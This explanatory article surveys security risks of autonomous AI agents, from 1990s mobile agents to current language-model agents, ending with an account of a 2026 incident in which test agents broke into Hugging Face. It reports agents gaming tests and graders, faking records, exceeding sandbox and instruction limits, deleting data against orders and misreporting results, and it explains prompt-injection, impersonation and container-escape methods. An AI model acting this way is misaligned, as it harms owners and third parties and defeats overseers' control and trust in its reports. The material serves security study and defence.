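# Security risks of autonomous software agents: rogue agents, unauthorised cloning and resource exhaustion

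## Software agents and what an attacker gains from their autonomy

A software agent is a computer program that acts for a person or an organisation and chooses its own steps towards a goal. In the 1990s companies were already building agents to shop, search and manage networks. Today's agents mostly run on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and their owners let them send email, run code and pay bills without anyone approving each step. This autonomy makes agents useful, but it also creates a security problem, because whoever takes control of an agent can use the freedom its owner gave it. The harm takes three main forms. An agent can go rogue, meaning that it does things its owner or host did not authorise. Someone can copy an agent without permission, or the agent can copy itself. An agent can also use so much computing capacity or money that it harms its owner or everybody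 who shares the machine.

A furniture workshop that keeps running out of varnish might set up a purchasing agent with a short instruction to keep the workshop supplied at a good price. The workshop is the agent's owner, the party on whose authority it acts. The agent has a budget of £2,000 a month and a credential, here a secret key that proves its identity to suppliers and unlocks the company's payment account. It runs on an agent platform, the software and machines that host agents and give them access to services. Here the platform is a rented server with email, a web browser and a link to the bank.

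*Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defined a software agent by its ability to exercise someone's authority, work autonomously towards a goal, and meet and interact with other agents. The authority matters most for security, because without the payment key the workshop's agent could only search.

### Agents that travelled and agents that stay put

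In the 1990s, the purchasing agent would have travelled to the seller's computer. Computers then mostly worked together by calling procedures on one another, with a request and a reply for every call. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) gives the example of deleting old files on a server. The user's computer asks for the list of files, then sends a separate request to delete each of the n old ones. That takes 2(n + 1) messages, or 102 for fifty files. General Magic, which published the paper, sold a system called Telescript that could instead send the program itself to the server to delete the files there. Sending the program takes one message, and the user can disconnect the phone line while it runs.

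A mobile agent can stop on one machine, move to another with its code and its state (whatever it has worked out so far), and continue there. In White's main example, a shopping agent travels to a warehouse's computer, checks the price of a product, waits for the price to fall to the level its client set, and returns with the result. The workshop's agent would have carried its varnish list from one supplier's machine to the next in the same way.

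A language-model agent uses a large language model to make its decisions. It acts through tools rather than by travelling. These tools are functions, such as "read this file" or "transfer this sum", that other software carries out. In the loop that *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes, the model reads the text in front of it and proposes an action, the surrounding software executes the action, and the result joins the text that the model reads before its next step. The purchasing agent can therefore look up the stock level, search suppliers' websites, ask for quotes by email, compare the answers and pay without anyone having written down that sequence in advance. The agent may also split the job and pass parts of it to sub-agents, along with some of the owner's authority.

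In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a small group of software agents around the clock on isolated virtual machines, with email accounts, long-term memory and a command line. By default, the software woke each agent every half hour to check for work. The agents rarely used this time to pursue their own projects and kept asking their owners for instructions, even when told to act independently. Buggy scheduling may have been part of the cause, and the observation dates from February 2026 and covers two models. An agent that takes little initiative for its owner may still do a great deal for a stranger who gives it detailed orders.

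The move from travelling agents to stationary ones also changed what comes in from outside. Platform operators in the 1990s had to guard against untrusted code. A language-model agent stays in one place and takes in untrusted text, such as web pages, emails and tool output. Some of that text may be disguised as instructions, an attack called prompt injection.

### Who attacks whom

Jansen and Karygiannis sorted the threats to mobile agents into four categories by attacker and target.

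- An agent can attack its platform. A supplier's server that accepts visiting agents runs code that outsiders wrote and that nobody on site has reviewed. A malicious visitor can slow the server down or, with enough access, shut it down.
- An agent can attack another agent. It might pose as a well-known varnish dealer and get the purchasing agent to hand over the company's card number.
- A platform can attack an agent. The host sees every instruction the agent executes and all the data it carries unencrypted, and it can tamper with the agent's messages, for instance by changing a "sell" into a "buy".
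- Outsiders can attack the system. Someone who intercepts the agent's purchase order in transit can send it again several times, and the workshop receives five deliveries of varnish.

The hostile platform was the hardest case. A digital signature can show whether a host has changed an agent's code, but Jansen and Karygiannis knew of no general way to detect changes to the agent's state or to the data it produced while visiting. If an agent returned with an unusual price, its owner could not easily tell whether the price was real or the host had altered it.

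NIST (2018) withdrew the guide on 1 August 2018, together with ten other old publications, and did not replace it. NIST said that current environments had become "significantly more complex than the environment treated in this publication". This reason concerns computing in general, and NIST did not reject the four directions, which still sort most attacks on agents reasonably well. They work least well for the most common danger today, a web page or email with instructions hidden in it. This belongs with the attacks by outsiders, if anywhere, but Jansen and Karygiannis had in mind people who intercept messages or break into machines. An attacker who plants such instructions does not need to do either and can wait for the agent to read them.

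### What a breach hands over

Suppose the workshop had no agent, only a stock program that reorders varnish whenever fewer than ten tins are left. An attacker who feeds it false numbers can do little more than make the workshop buy too much varnish, because reordering varnish is all the program does. A flaw that lets the attacker run his own code is far worse, but he has to find the flaw and write the code. An attacker who takes control of the purchasing agent can do much more, using abilities the agent already has.

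An attacker's most obvious gain is the authority that the owner has given the agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and then changes contracts and approves payments. This raises no alarm because the records show a trusted agent doing its normal work. Nothing in the scenario requires exotic technology.

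An agent also works out the steps to a goal it is given, so an attacker doesn't have to know which function to trigger and how, as they would with an ordinary program. An agent that can find a cheaper varnish supplier for the workshop can also find the folder where the contracts are, even if the attacker knows nothing about the workshop's systems.

Agents also retain information between conversations. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied kept their memory and operating instructions in files that the software fed to the model at every turn, and the agents could edit all of those files. An attacker's change to these files can outlast the conversation in which he made it. A false note about a "preferred supplier" could steer the purchasing agent's orders for months.

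Many agents can also create other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that some systems spawn sub-agents for parts of a task, and Jansen and Karygiannis earlier listed self-cloning among the things that made mobile agents hard to design and manage. One breach may therefore leave the owner with several agents to find and stop.

What an attacker gains depends on what the owner has entrusted to the agent. In 1999, Jansen and Karygiannis therefore proposed splitting the work between two agents. A "window shopping" agent visits vendors and compares prices but cannot pay or sign. A second agent, which never leaves a trusted machine, completes the sale. The owner can tolerate losing the first agent. This arrangement is less convenient, however, and the fictional organisation in the Australian guidance granted broad access specifically "to reduce friction".

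### Three forms of attack, and how one leads to another

A rogue agent acts outside what its owner or platform authorised. Jansen and Karygiannis used the term for a visiting agent that carried malicious code. Current usage is wider and includes agents that nobody has attacked. OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of software security risks, includes rogue agents among its ten risks for agentic applications and describes them in terms of misalignment, concealment and self-directed action.

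Unauthorised cloning is the copying of an agent, with its state or credentials, by someone not entitled to do so. Most of the damage comes from the copied credentials, because agents prove who they are with secret keys. A varnish supplier would treat a copy of the purchasing agent with the right key as the real one. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal these keys when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them badly. A related danger is replication, in which an agent creates further running agents or copies of itself.

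An attacker can exhaust an agent's resources without controlling it. The adversary in *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) compromises neither the agent nor its host, but induces the agent to process far more text than its task requires. Providers charge for language models by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word, so the owner pays for the extra text. Security people call this denial of wallet if the aim is to run up the bill, and denial of service if the aim is to make the system unavailable. Before the term "denial of wallet" existed, Jansen and Karygiannis pointed out that where an agent pays for processor time, anyone who floods it with messages costs it money as well as slowing it down.

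These attacks work well together. Say the purchasing agent goes rogue after reading a poisoned web page and sends its key to a stranger, who starts ten copies. If each copy checks only its own spending against the £2,000 limit, the workshop can lose £20,000 in a month while every copy stays within budget. The sequence can also run in reverse, starting without an attacker. In another of the Australian scenarios, a small flaw makes a group of agents replan and hand tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents fail and invent results, which others accept as true. In the confusion, one agent picks a malicious tool, and the tool's instructions compromise a neighbouring agent.

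Shapira and colleagues report a two-week test on live systems in which twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents described above. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, consumed resources without control, fell into denial-of-service conditions and passed unsafe practices on to one another. The test shows that such failures happen, but it was not designed to measure how often. The conditions also favoured the attackers, because the agents had unrestricted use of the command line and no limits on their tools. Some attempts still failed, including a request for help with forging emails, which the agent refused.

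### Is any of this new?

A sceptic can reply that stolen keys, excessive privileges and programs that use too many resources are as old as networked computing. Jansen and Karygiannis wrote that many of the threats they described had counterparts in conventional systems, and that mobile agents broadened their scale. The Australian Signals Directorate now says similarly that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, that organisations should protect them within their existing security programmes, and that autonomy and complexity amplify the familiar risks. This is plainly right for the procurement scenario, where narrower permissions, checked at every request, would have stopped most of the damage, as they would with a careless human clerk who had too many passwords.

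Other differences are harder to explain by scale alone. Programmers can keep commands separate from data in an ordinary application, so attacks that mix the two exploit a mistake that someone can fix. A language model receives its owner's instruction and a stranger's web page as the same kind of text, and both affect what it does next. The agent is useful because it can act on what it reads, but this also lets an attacker influence it through that text.

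Another difference is that agents can cause harm without an attacker or an identifiable defect. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) separates the risks that agents share with other software from those that come from the models inside them, and includes among the latter an uncompromised model that pursues the wrong objective. The Australian guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they cause restarts. Jansen and Karygiannis allowed for accidental harm through programming errors, but in this example no programmer wrote the faulty step, and the agent is doing well by the measure its owner chose.

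Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, goes further, arguing that some threats arise only when agents interact. Agents that communicate in free-form language instead of through rigid interfaces could collude in secret or spread an attack through a whole network, and securing each agent separately would not prevent this. This claim is the least settled, because the paper is a research agenda that names more threats than it measures. The unsafe habits that spread among agents in the two-week test do give it some small-scale support.

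*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to NIST's request widely agreed that agents present new threats. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the request had asked specifically for threats unique to agents. Respondents also widely agreed that established security principles remain relevant and need adapting, which is probably the more useful finding. Old controls cannot guarantee that the purchasing agent will ignore a poisoned web page, but a bank limit on the combined spending of every copy that uses the workshop's key holds whatever the agent has read.

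## How an agent becomes rogue and what it can then do

The workshop's purchasing agent can come to work against the workshop in four ways. Its builder may have designed it to do so. An outsider may redirect it through something it reads or has stored in memory. An attacker may tamper with a component it depends on or steal its key. Finally, the agent may overstep its instructions without any attack. The repairs differ considerably between these cases, but the damage differs less because the agent's credentials and tools always limit what it can do.

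### An agent built to do harm

Like the malicious visiting agents of the 1990s, this kind of agent is written by the attacker and arrives as a finished program. The admission check fails because the platform, or the agents already on it, accept the agent without establishing who built it.

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a current impersonation attack. Agents from different organisations can find one another through published descriptions of what each one does. An attacker copies a legitimate agent's description and registers a fake agent under it. Other agents accept the fake and send it their messages, which the attacker can then read or change.

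Such an agent starts with only the rights that the platform gives any newcomer and whatever the other agents tell it, so the attacker still has to work for access that a hijacked agent would already have. It is also hard to say which agents are malicious. Schroeder de Witt counts open systems, where agents with competing objectives meet, as multi-agent systems. A varnish supplier's sales agent that bargains hard is doing its job, even though it works against the workshop. If it poses as a different supplier to get the workshop's card number, it has broken the platform's rules and gone rogue.

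### An honest agent that obeys a stranger

Prompt injection requires only text placed where the agent will read it. Sotiropoulos gives an example modelled on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends an employee an email containing a hidden instruction. When the employee later asks the assistant to summarise the conversation, the assistant follows the instruction, collecting earlier emails and attachments and sending them outside the company. The employee has not clicked on anything suspicious, and the access checks all pass because the assistant is using the employee's own permissions. The attack works because the system relied on the model alone to separate the owner's instructions from other people's text, and the model failed to do so.

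Poisoned memory works more slowly. In an attack on Google's Gemini that Sotiropoulos also describes, the attacker's text entered the assistant's long-term memory and influenced its behaviour weeks later, when deleting the original message would no longer have helped.

Shapira and colleagues tried many such approaches on six agents in a two-week test. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents talked to their owners, to strangers and to one another by email and on the chat service Discord. The paper describes eleven main cases, most of them failures, and five more in which the agents mostly resisted the testers.

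In one case, a researcher persuaded an agent to write a "constitution" for its chat server with him. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document. He later added new rules, some presented as holidays with special customs, and the agent followed them when he reminded it to check. It removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked. Nothing in the set-up alerted the agent's owner when the rules changed.

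In a cruder trick, an impostor took on the owner's display name. In the channel where the impostor had already aroused suspicion, the agent compared account numbers and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it had no record of that conversation and accepted the name, although it could have checked the account number there too. On the impostor's orders, it deleted the files that held its memory and operating instructions and reassigned administrative access.

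Strangers often obtained information from agents without pretending to be someone else. One agent handed over a list of 124 emails to somebody who claimed to be in a hurry. Another refused to reveal the social security number in an email, then supplied the whole email, including the number. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the agents' inability to reliably tell whom they served and what they owed to other people, so they tended to comply with whoever spoke most recently, urgently or forcefully.

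The agents did resist some attacks. One refused instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, then more than a dozen variations on fake system commands. Two others rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right, but they checked the claim by asking the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the claim had been true. Shapira and colleagues warn against treating failed attacks as reassuring, since several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

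### The confused deputy

Most of these cases are versions of the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988. A confused deputy is a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, a stranger cannot pay from the workshop's account, but the purchasing agent can. If the stranger gets the agent to make the payment, the bank cannot tell whose idea it was. Tighter passwords do not prevent this, because the agent's key is valid and the bank accepts it.

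Agents that delegate work to one another make the problem worse. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a programming assistant holds a powerful key to a company's code on the hosting service GitHub. While the assistant hands over a task, the key leaks to a coordinating agent that should have far fewer rights. An attacker then sends the coordinating agent a request, and it uses the key to publish or delete a private code repository.

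Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, measured how easily a whole team of agents can become a confused deputy. They tested three open-source frameworks for building such teams (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) in five configurations, close to their default settings. In a typical team, an agent called the orchestrator plans the work. It sends one agent to read files or web pages and another to run code, and uses their reports to decide what to do next.

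The attack exploited those reports. The user asked the team to open a web page, which contained a false error message that suggested running a program. The agent that read the page reported this as an ordinary technical obstacle. The orchestrator accepted the report, looked for a way round the obstacle and had the program run. In most trials that program would have given an outsider control of the machine.

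Averaged across the models, the attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the configuration. It succeeded every time against some combinations of model and orchestrator. The researchers repeated each variant ten times and varied both the user's wording and the style of the error message. Three older prompt-injection templates almost never worked on the same systems. GPT-4o never ran the malicious program when users openly asked for it, but teams built on GPT-4o ran it in more than half of the trials when the request arrived as an error message.

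One agent's refusal did not always protect the team. In one run, the coding agent declined to write harmful code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it. In several other runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into its output, but it reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead. Another team finished a harmless task, then explored the folder on its own initiative, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

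Triedman and colleagues present this as a new kind of attack, distinct from prompt injection, because it targets the coordination between agents rather than one agent's reasoning. Whether it is distinct depends on how prompt injection is defined, since an attacker still places text where a model will read it and act on it. The older templates may also have failed partly because nobody had adapted them to teams. The four models tested, two from OpenAI and two from Google, were current in 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's models. The more durable finding is that checking each agent separately gives a false picture of the team.

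After such a breach, the attacker can reach at least everything in the environment where the code runs. Many owners run the code in a container, a form of sandbox that isolates programs from the rest of the machine. But Triedman and colleagues point out that an agent's container often holds passwords, calendars and emails that the agent needs for its work. They tried to steal personal data this way on CrewAI and succeeded in 3% to 65% of trials, depending on the models and on whether the malicious content was in a local file or a web page. An attacker may also escape the container. Sotiropoulos cites a demonstration with Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, in which a web page led the agent to run an attacker's commands, which exploited configuration mistakes to reach the host machine.

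### Tampered parts and stolen keys

An attacker can change an agent's components rather than the content it reads. Agents load tools, extensions and packaged instructions from third parties, often while running, and Sotiropoulos notes that they tend to trust these components without much verification. The workshop may have tested its purchasing agent carefully in March but be running a different one in April, because the developer of a price-comparison tool has released an update.

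The altered part does not need to contain malicious code in the usual sense. In one example in Sotiropoulos, an attacker manipulates the information that a GitHub tool returns so that it suggests a follow-up step. The agent treats the suggestion as guidance on how to do its job and carries it out with its own valid credentials. This is technically prompt injection, but a poisoned tool can affect every agent that uses it, not just an agent that happens to visit a poisoned web page.

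An attacker who steals an agent's credential can impersonate the agent without altering it. Authentication succeeds, and the attacker may spend the workshop's budget while the real agent goes on buying varnish as before. An owner who examines only the agent's memory and instructions will find nothing wrong with them. To stop the attacker, the owner needs to revoke the credential.

### Overstepping without an attacker

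Some agents exceed their authority while trying to do what somebody asked. AHEAD's *When Your Agent Goes Rogue* (2026), an article from an IT services company, recounts two cases at Meta. In one, Summer Yue, a director of alignment there, reported that her agent had deleted about 200 messages from her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. The agent's context window, the amount of text its model can consider at once, had filled up during the work, and her instruction may have dropped out of it. Either way, the delete function did not require her confirmation, so the safeguard depended on the model following her instruction.

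In the other case, an agent posted technical advice on an internal forum without asking the engineer who was using it. The advice was wrong. The agent took no other action, but a colleague with wider access followed the advice and exposed large amounts of company and user data to unauthorised engineers for two hours.

The agents in the two-week test also overreached without any attacker planning it. A researcher who had shared a secret with one agent by email pressed it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting single messages, so it proposed resetting its whole email account and did so when she agreed. Its owner lost the email set-up, and the secret stayed in the mailbox on the provider's server even though the agent had reported it gone. Shapira and colleagues rate such agents on a published scale of autonomy from zero to five. The agents took level-four actions, such as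 installing software and changing their own configuration, but their grasp of their own limits was at level two, where a system can carry out defined subtasks but does not recognise when to hand over to a person.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

An agent may also drop a rule because it sees other agents getting away with breaking it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting agents again in each round. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass all the tests. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task, and forbade tricks to get round the tests, so an agent that passed the faulty test by such a trick had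 broken a rule.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that kept a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. The paper calls the early cheating spontaneous, and nobody planted it, but the instructions came close to pointing out the loophole.

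When the record showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating still spread when the cheats were rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may take the label as permission, or they may learn a method from the record, since it contains code that passes where every honest attempt has failed. Both probably contribute, because an identical cheat spread without the "accepted" label but spread much further with it.

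Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. But in a separate experiment with small teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat carried no label.

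Cheating did not always carry over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation, at 70% against 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

These numbers mostly describe one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which powered about four-fifths of the agents. In one experiment, 96% of Luna agents cheated after a single accepted cheat, compared with 58% for its sibling GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often the process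 would start in ordinary use. Still, if one of the workshop's purchasing agents skips a required approval and the shared order book marks the order as accepted, the others may start skipping approvals too.

### Why a rogue agent looks like an insider

An outside intruder usually has to do something conspicuous, such as guess passwords or connect from an unfamiliar machine, whereas a rogue agent logs in with the right key from its usual server and uses tools its owner installed. Dishonest or careless employees have long posed the same problem for security teams. *Rogue agents*, a training page from the security company Snyk, adds that each of the agent's actions can look reasonable alone. Ordering fifty tins of varnish, adding a new supplier and changing a delivery address are each normal. A control that examines one action at a time will approve all three, even though together, in one afternoon,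 they may amount to theft.

Sotiropoulos advises companies to treat odd behaviour in an agent as they would an insider threat, and to watch for unexpected tool use and new communication partners. Unlike an employee who steals, who usually knows it and may fear being caught, a hijacked agent may be following an order that its model wrongly treats as legitimate. The threat of dismissal does not deter it, and it can complete many transactions before anyone checks the log.

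### What OWASP means by "Rogue Agents"

OWASP (2025) published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December, after consulting more than a hundred specialists. The tenth entry is "Rogue Agents" (ASI10). Sotiropoulos, who co-led the work, describes these as compromised or malicious agents that depart from their intended goals, collude, copy themselves or take over workflows, "acting as autonomous insider threats within agent ecosystems". This wording comes from a slide labelled "Release Candidate", so the final text may differ in detail.

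The first entry on the list, Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), covers attacks that change an agent's goal by manipulating what it reads. ASI10 is more about what the agent does once it has departed from its purpose. According to *OWASP ASI10*, a glossary entry by the security vendor PointGuard AI, one sign of an ASI10 case is that the unauthorised behaviour continues after somebody has removed the malicious source. If the workshop deletes a poisoned email and the agent keeps sending data to the stranger instead of going back to buying varnish, the hijacked agent belongs under ASI10 as well.

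According to SC Media, the list describes Cascading Failures (ASI08) as the amplification of an initial defect until it affects the whole system. This can happen without a rogue agent. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a monitoring agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack and alerts the defence agents, which follow their procedures and shut down parts of the network. The company suffers an outage, although only the monitoring agent made a mistake.

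One incident can fall under several entries, because the same slides name repeated injections and compromised components among the causes of rogue behaviour. The short definition, which covers compromised or malicious agents, also fits its own main example badly. In that example, an agent on the programming platform Replit invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database, and the slides mention no attacker. OWASP's launch announcement fits this case better because it associates the entry with misalignment and self-directed action.

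### The dispute over the word

Some writers on AI safety reserve "rogue" for a system that pursues aims of its own against the people in charge of it. On this view, an assistant that forwards emails because of a hidden instruction has been manipulated, and calling it rogue draws attention away from the attacker and from the company that gave it too much access. A practical reason for the distinction is that removing the bad input may fix a hijacked agent but would not fix one with aims of its own, which might also try to avoid correction.

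Security bodies mostly use "rogue" for any agent that acts outside its authority. Snyk's definition, for example, includes malicious and compromised agents that leave their "intended function or authorized scope". The best reason for this usage is that people can observe when an agent exceeds its authority. When a workshop notices strange orders from its agent, it does not know whether the cause is a poisoned web page, a bad update or the model itself, but it has to block the agent's key in each case.

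An agent's aims are also hard to establish later. The Replit agent gave misleading answers instead of reporting that it had deleted the database, but Sotiropoulos puts "deceptive" in quotation marks and insists that such behaviour is "not a Terminator movie". Shapira and colleagues use words like "believed" and "refused" for convenience and make no claims about what goes on inside their agents. Asking the model does not settle the question either, because its written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour, as Vaid notes.

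The wide usage is therefore better for deciding when to intervene, provided that whoever investigates afterwards identifies the cause. But it assumes that somebody has specified what the agent may do. In the two-week test, agents listed files and ran commands for visitors their owners had never mentioned. It is hard to say whether those agents exceeded their authority, because nobody had told them its limits.

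## What rogue agents have done in real incidents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and nobody had hijacked them. They broke limits OpenAI had set in their instructions and in the network around them. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day.

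### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The test, ExploitGym, uses 898 tasks to measure how well a model can hack. In each task, the agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Under the instructions, agents could use only that weakness, and any other route would count as a failure.

OpenAI runs such tests to find out the worst a model could do, so it had switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. The main remaining safeguard was each agent's sandbox, which had no direct internet connection and no approved way to contact the other agents. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran on its own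 network. They all shared this server, which could reach the internet.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the specified weakness, which makes those tasks unsolvable. 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

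### From a request for help to a break-in

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a short request for help on the package server, where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent with a large remaining budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others persuaded agents that were nearly out of budget to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks.

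The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They held back from submitting them because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader they expected. Some hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how it worked.

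The agents got past OpenAI's network controls and Hugging Face's defences by combining previously unknown software flaws with access keys they found exposed on the internet.

On the afternoon of 11 July, an agent ran its first commands on a Hugging Face server. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from one compromised process to administrator-level access on several groups of machines. METR estimates that over 90% of the 533 agents established on the message board at the time joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly.

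They ran code in 41 of Hugging Face's production worker processes, which handle datasets, and took credentials for its databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging system. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied private data, some of it into public datasets. They also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base for the attack. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

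A few agents refused to join the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called it "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning and added "We won't." Another agent hesitated because its task did not cover outside systems. A fellow agent with no more authority then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. Agents in the two-week test by Shapira and colleagues had shown the same weakness towards people who sounded urgent.

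### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. It locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's agents were still active and were now inside OpenAI's research network, where they gained administrator control of a group of machines on 19 July. The same day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the package server's credentials, and OpenAI began stopping the test. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in to its own systems, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July and stopped all use and training of the research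 model on 25 July.

Most of the attack on Hugging Face had ended before anyone locked the agents out. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them but does not know which one.

OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. Agents in training had built a similar message board in May, and one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using it and noticed forbidden internet access late that month. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents scanning the research network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the package server and took it down, an unintended denial of service. OpenAI then revoked the agents' credentials, closed the flaw it had found and rebuilt the server. It resumed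 testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight.

The monitoring tools raised alarms, and some staff knew what the agents were doing. The people who led the response on 5 July found signs that an intruder had gained administrator control of the package server and handled it as a security incident. But they did not understand that agents were using the server to communicate, or why that mattered.

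### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI names four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to get a high score, continuing with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals.

Training may have encouraged the cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, used it to copy the original and received a reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, so the agent was more likely to try something similar next time. OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that this kind of probing became more common during part of a run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but its more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes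 this grew out of legitimate training in teamwork.

The evidence on persistence comes from the incident itself, where the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to find the board and join in.

This explanation is plausible, but it is based on trends in training records. To establish the cause, somebody would have to train a similar model without those rewards and see whether it behaved better. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed".

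OpenAI and METR emphasise different motives. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that were trying to find the solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the grader, since many were already sure that their tasks had no solution. This matters because hiding the answers better would help if agents are looking for solutions, but would do little if they are trying to understand the grader.

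METR's and OpenAI's accounts of tampering are also hard to reconcile. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had faked part of the record so that it showed one command while the computer ran another. All the examples it found were small trials. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but the two may have counted different things. Both found that the agents were trying to fool the automatic grader rather than people, but a false record would also mislead a human investigator.

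OpenAI also tested whether its usual safeguards would have helped. It estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also estimates that the instructions and surrounding software of its public products could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI made both estimates itself, after it knew what to look for.

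### What the outside investigation could check

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material they read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the earlier message boards in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, the effectiveness of the safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, or OpenAI's response. OpenAI's explanation of what training reinforced has therefore not been independently checked.

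METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, and METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

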